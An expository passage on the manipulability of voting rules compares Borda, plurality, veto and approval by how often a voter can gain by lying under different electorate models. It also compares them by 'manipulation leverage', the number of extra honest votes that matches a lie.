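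### Can anyone gain, or can this voter gain?

With three alternatives and scores $(1, t, 0)$, two kinds of voter can help b overtake a:

- A voter with the ranking b, a, c can move a to the bottom, which shifts the gap by $t$.
- A voter with the ranking c, b, a can move b to the top, which shifts it by $1-t$.

Of the two shifts, only the larger affects whether any voter can gain, and it is ½ under Borda and 1 under plurality and veto. The gap also varies a little less under Borda, which makes close races more common, but this offsets only part of the benefit of the smaller shift. Borda's chance of manipulation is therefore about 58% of plurality's in a large electorate, and no other value of $t$ gives a lower chance.

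The comparison changes if we ask about one particular voter. When a narrowly beats b under plurality, only voters with the ranking c, b, a can gain by lying, and they make up about a sixth of an impartial culture. Under veto, only voters with the ranking b, a, c can. Under Borda both groups can, which is about a third of the voters. With 1,000 voters, the chance that a given voter can gain by lying is about 0.9% under Borda and 0.8% under plurality and veto.

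This matters for a well-known result in favour of Borda. Saari (1990), in *Susceptibility to manipulation*, measures how often a small group of voters can reverse the order of two alternatives, assuming that every distribution of rankings in the electorate is equally likely. He concludes that the least susceptible rule is Borda for three alternatives, the rule with scores 1, 1, 0, 0 for four, and the rule with scores 2, 2, 1, 0, 0 for five. He also finds that plurality and veto are always tied as the most susceptible.

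But Saari gives the two kinds of strategic voter equal weight. The average of $t$ and $1-t$ is ½ for every rule, so with three alternatives the measure depends only on how common close races are. The proof for three alternatives is wrong about this frequency because it leaves out some corners of the region whose volume it needs. With the full volume, the measure is proportional to 5/9 for Borda and 1/2 for plurality and veto, so Borda is worst by a small margin. The results for more alternatives use the same method.

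Borda's advantage with three alternatives therefore depends on measuring manipulability by whether any voter can gain. In *On the average minimum size of a manipulating coalition*, Pritchard and Slinko reach a similar conclusion in a different way. They study an average threshold size for manipulating coalitions in large electorates and prove that, among scoring rules, Borda has the largest threshold when there are three or four alternatives.

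Saari also points out, independently of the calculation, that the best rule depends on who might be strategic. Suppose a and b are the only serious contenders. If nobody ranks c first, no one has a reason to lie under plurality, since everybody already votes for the contender she prefers. If nobody ranks c last, no one has a reason to lie under veto, since everybody already vetoes the contender she likes less.

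### Five or more alternatives

Borda loses its lead when there are more alternatives. Pritchard and Wilson calculate how many voters must lie together to change the result of a large election. In a close race, that number is the score gap between the top two alternatives divided by the largest change one voter can make to that gap. If top place earns 1 point and last place 0, the largest change is 1 under $k$-approval and $(m-2)/(m-1)$ under Borda.

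Under Borda, a voter can gain at most half a point by lying when there are three alternatives, but eight-ninths when there are ten, so Borda's advantage in this respect almost disappears as alternatives are added. A ballot that approves some alternatives affects the gap between a and b only if the voter approves exactly one of them, which happens most often when she approves half the list. Approving about half the alternatives therefore spreads the totals further apart and makes close races rarer, while the most that one voter can change by lying stays the same.

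The next table follows from their formulas. For each rule, it shows the chance that a single voter can gain in a large impartial culture, as a percentage of the chance under plurality. Plurality and veto are both at 100%.

| Alternatives | Borda | Approval of half the alternatives, rounded down |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58% | 100% (this is plurality) |
| 4 | 77% | 87% |
| 5 | 85% | 82% |
| 6 | 87% | 75% |
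| 10 | 84% | 60% |

Pritchard and Wilson conclude that the rules differ little with five alternatives, and they favour approving half with six or more. A voter who knows every ballot can rarely gain by lying under this rule. However, it always fails the regret test when there are at least three voters and four alternatives, because a voter who knows only the winner will sometimes find a lie that cannot hurt her.

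The veto rule has an advantage only against large coalitions. If b comes second and more than $n/m$ voters veto it, those voters can block b on their own. They like b least, so they will not join a coalition to elect it, and any such coalition fails whatever its size. With three alternatives, this protects about half of all large elections, whereas under every other scoring rule a big enough coalition can nearly always change the winner. With six alternatives, the protection is barely noticeable. A lone voter can gain only when the top two are nearly level, and then neither has more than $n/m$ vetoes, so the protection does not apply.

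### When voters' opinions are correlated

Few real electorates look like an impartial culture. Pritchard and Wilson defend it as a demanding test, because no alternative has built-in support and the margins are narrow. If voters are independent but one alternative is more popular, its expected lead grows in proportion to $n$, and the chance of a near tie shrinks exponentially.

Baharad and Neeman let voters' opinions resemble those of their neighbours, as long as the resemblance fades quickly with distance and each ranking is equally likely for each voter. They find that the chance of manipulation still shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, because distant groups of voters cancel out much as independent individuals do.

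Correlation across the whole electorate has a larger effect. One model of it, the impartial anonymous culture, starts with an urn containing one ball for each possible ranking. Each voter in turn draws a ball, adopts its ranking, and returns it with another ball of the same kind. Early draws make some rankings more common, and these differences persist, so the margin between alternatives typically grows in proportion to $n$. The model makes every way of dividing the electorate among the rankings equally likely.

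*On Asymptotic Coalitional Strategy-Proofness of Social Choice Rules under the IAC Assumption* (Slinko, 2002) proves that under this model the share of cases that $k$ voters can manipulate is less than $Ck/n$, where $C$ depends only on the number of alternatives. The chance of manipulation therefore falls much faster than in an impartial culture. For three alternatives and 1,000 voters, the large-electorate approximations are as follows.

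| Rule | Impartial culture | Impartial anonymous culture |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | 2.7% | 0.21% |
| Plurality | 4.6% | 0.31% |
| Veto | 4.6% | 0.44% |

Borda still does best here, but plurality and veto are no longer equal. In this model, close races are more common under veto than under plurality, because two alternatives are more likely to both have few vetoes than to both have many first places.

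Whichever model is right, lying is worth little effort in a large electorate. Baharad and Neeman argue that if working out how to lie took even a little effort, scoring rules would be robust to manipulation there. Borda is said to have answered critics that his scheme was meant only for honest men, but on this argument it does not need honest voters when the electorate is large.

### How many honest votes a lie is worth

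How often a voter can gain doesn't determine how much she gains. Rankings alone can't measure the gain in satisfaction, because a voter who gets her second choice instead of her third may care a great deal or hardly at all. *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* (Berker, Conitzer and colleagues, 2026) measures the gain in votes instead. It counts how many like-minded neighbours a voter would need to bring to the polls, if she voted honestly, to do at least as well as with her best lie.

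Write $P + kP_i$ for the profile $P$ with $k$ extra copies of voter $i$'s honest ballot. The extra copies are always at least as good as lying if, for every voter $i$, profile $P$ and false ballot $P_i'$,

$$f(P + kP_i) \succeq_i f(P_i', P_{-i}).$$

The manipulation leverage of a rule is the smallest $k$ such that this holds for $k$ and every larger number, or infinity if there is no such $k$. The condition on larger numbers matters for rules such as instant-runoff voting, under which extra honest votes can hurt the people who cast them. This never happens under a scoring rule. If $k = 0$ is enough, the rule is strategy-proof.

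The leverage of plurality grows with the electorate:

$$\left\lceil \frac{n-1}{2} \right\rceil.$$

Suppose 50 of 101 voters vote for a, 50 for b and one for c, and a wins the tie. The voter for c ranks c first, b second and a last, so she can elect b by voting for b instead. Adding honest copies of her ballot raises only c's total. If c loses ties to a, electing c takes 50 added copies, which give it 51 votes to a's 50.

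The voter never needs more than the formula gives. If she can change the winner from a to y by voting for y instead of her favourite, y must have been within one vote of a. Her original vote went to neither of them, so a has at most half the votes, and the extra copies take her favourite above half.

For Borda, the leverage is $m-2$, whatever the number of voters. If a voter prefers b to a, her honest ballot puts b at least one point ahead of a. No ballot can put b more than $m-1$ points ahead, so a lie shifts the gap by at most $m-2$ points, while each extra copy of her honest ballot shifts it by at least one. Suppose there are five alternatives, she honestly ranks b first and a second, and a leads b by three points. Ranking a last removes the lead, as would three extra copies of her honest ballot. With three alternatives, the leverage is one, so one extra honest copy shifts the gap at least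 as far as any lie.

Which of the two rules has the lower leverage depends on the numbers of voters and alternatives.

| Voters | Alternatives | Plurality | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40 | 3 | 38 |
| 6 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 500 | 3 |

Plurality is better when $\lceil (n-1)/2 \rceil < m-2$, and Borda is better when the inequality is reversed. Berker and colleagues proved that, when $n$ is a multiple of four, no other scoring rule beats both.

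To see why, suppose first place earns 1 point and last place earns 0, and a voter ranks b immediately above a, in places that differ by $d$ points. Lying can raise b's score relative to a's by up to $1-d$, and each extra copy of the honest ballot raises it by $d$, so it can take $1/d - 1$ copies to match the lie. The $m-1$ differences between adjacent places add up to 1, so unless they are all equal, as under Borda, at least one is smaller than $1/(m-1)$. A voter who ranks b and a in those two places may need more than $m-2$ copies.

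She needs fewer copies than that only if an alternative she likes even better wins first. This limits the leverage of plurality, where every step below the first is zero but enough copies eventually elect her favourite. In a large electorate, electing an alternative she likes even better takes many copies, and in the cases that decide the theorem it takes at least as many as under plurality.

Borda's advantage extends beyond scoring rules. Berker and colleagues also proved that any rule that treats all voters equally and lets every alternative win in some profile has leverage of at least $m-2$ for some number of voters.

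### Why the veto rule has infinite leverage

Suppose that everybody ranks b first, a second and z last, and that a beats b in a tie. Under veto, honest voters all veto z, so a and b tie with no vetoes and a wins. Adding more voters who cast the same honest ballot only adds vetoes against z, so a still wins however many are added. But any one voter can elect b by vetoing a instead of z.

Every scoring rule with $s_1 = s_2$ has infinite leverage for the same reason. Each honest copy gives a and b the same number of points, so no number of copies can break the tie in b's favour. Voter tie-breaking doesn't change this, because the example still works if the designated voter is the only one who prefers a to b.

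Under veto, the problem arises whenever a voter can gain by lying, not only in unusual profiles. In every such case her last choice has not won, and adding honest copies of her ballot only pushes it further behind. These copies never change the winner, so no number of them can match the gain from lying.

The next table compares four rules with five alternatives and 1,000 voters, using an impartial culture for the frequencies.

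| Rule | Regret-free with fixed-order tie-breaking? | Chance that some voter can gain | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | Yes | 8.2% | Infinite |
| Plurality | No | 8.2% | 500 |
| Borda | No | 7.0% | 3 |
| 2-approval | No | 6.7% | Infinite |

Veto both passes the regret test and has infinite leverage because an honest ballot counts only against the voter's last choice. This makes lying risky for a voter who knows only the winner. But an honest ballot does nothing for her favourite, so adding more ballots like it cannot help her favourite. Under Borda, the safe swap that causes regret moves only one point from one alternative to the other.

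The two criteria therefore apply to voters with different information, and conclusions from one do not carry over to the other. Leverage matters when voters can find out how others will vote, as in a shareholders' meeting where large blocs announce their intentions and an investor can buy more votes. The regret test matters when voters learn only the result.

Leverage is also a worst-case measure, so it can exaggerate the power of a typical lie. Plurality's leverage of about half the electorate comes from elections in which the liar's favourite has hardly any support. In an impartial culture with three alternatives and 10,000 voters, the third alternative is usually not far behind when the first two are nearly level. A supporter of the third who could gain by voting for one of the first two would usually need fewer than 100 extra honest votes to do as well, although the leverage is 5,000.
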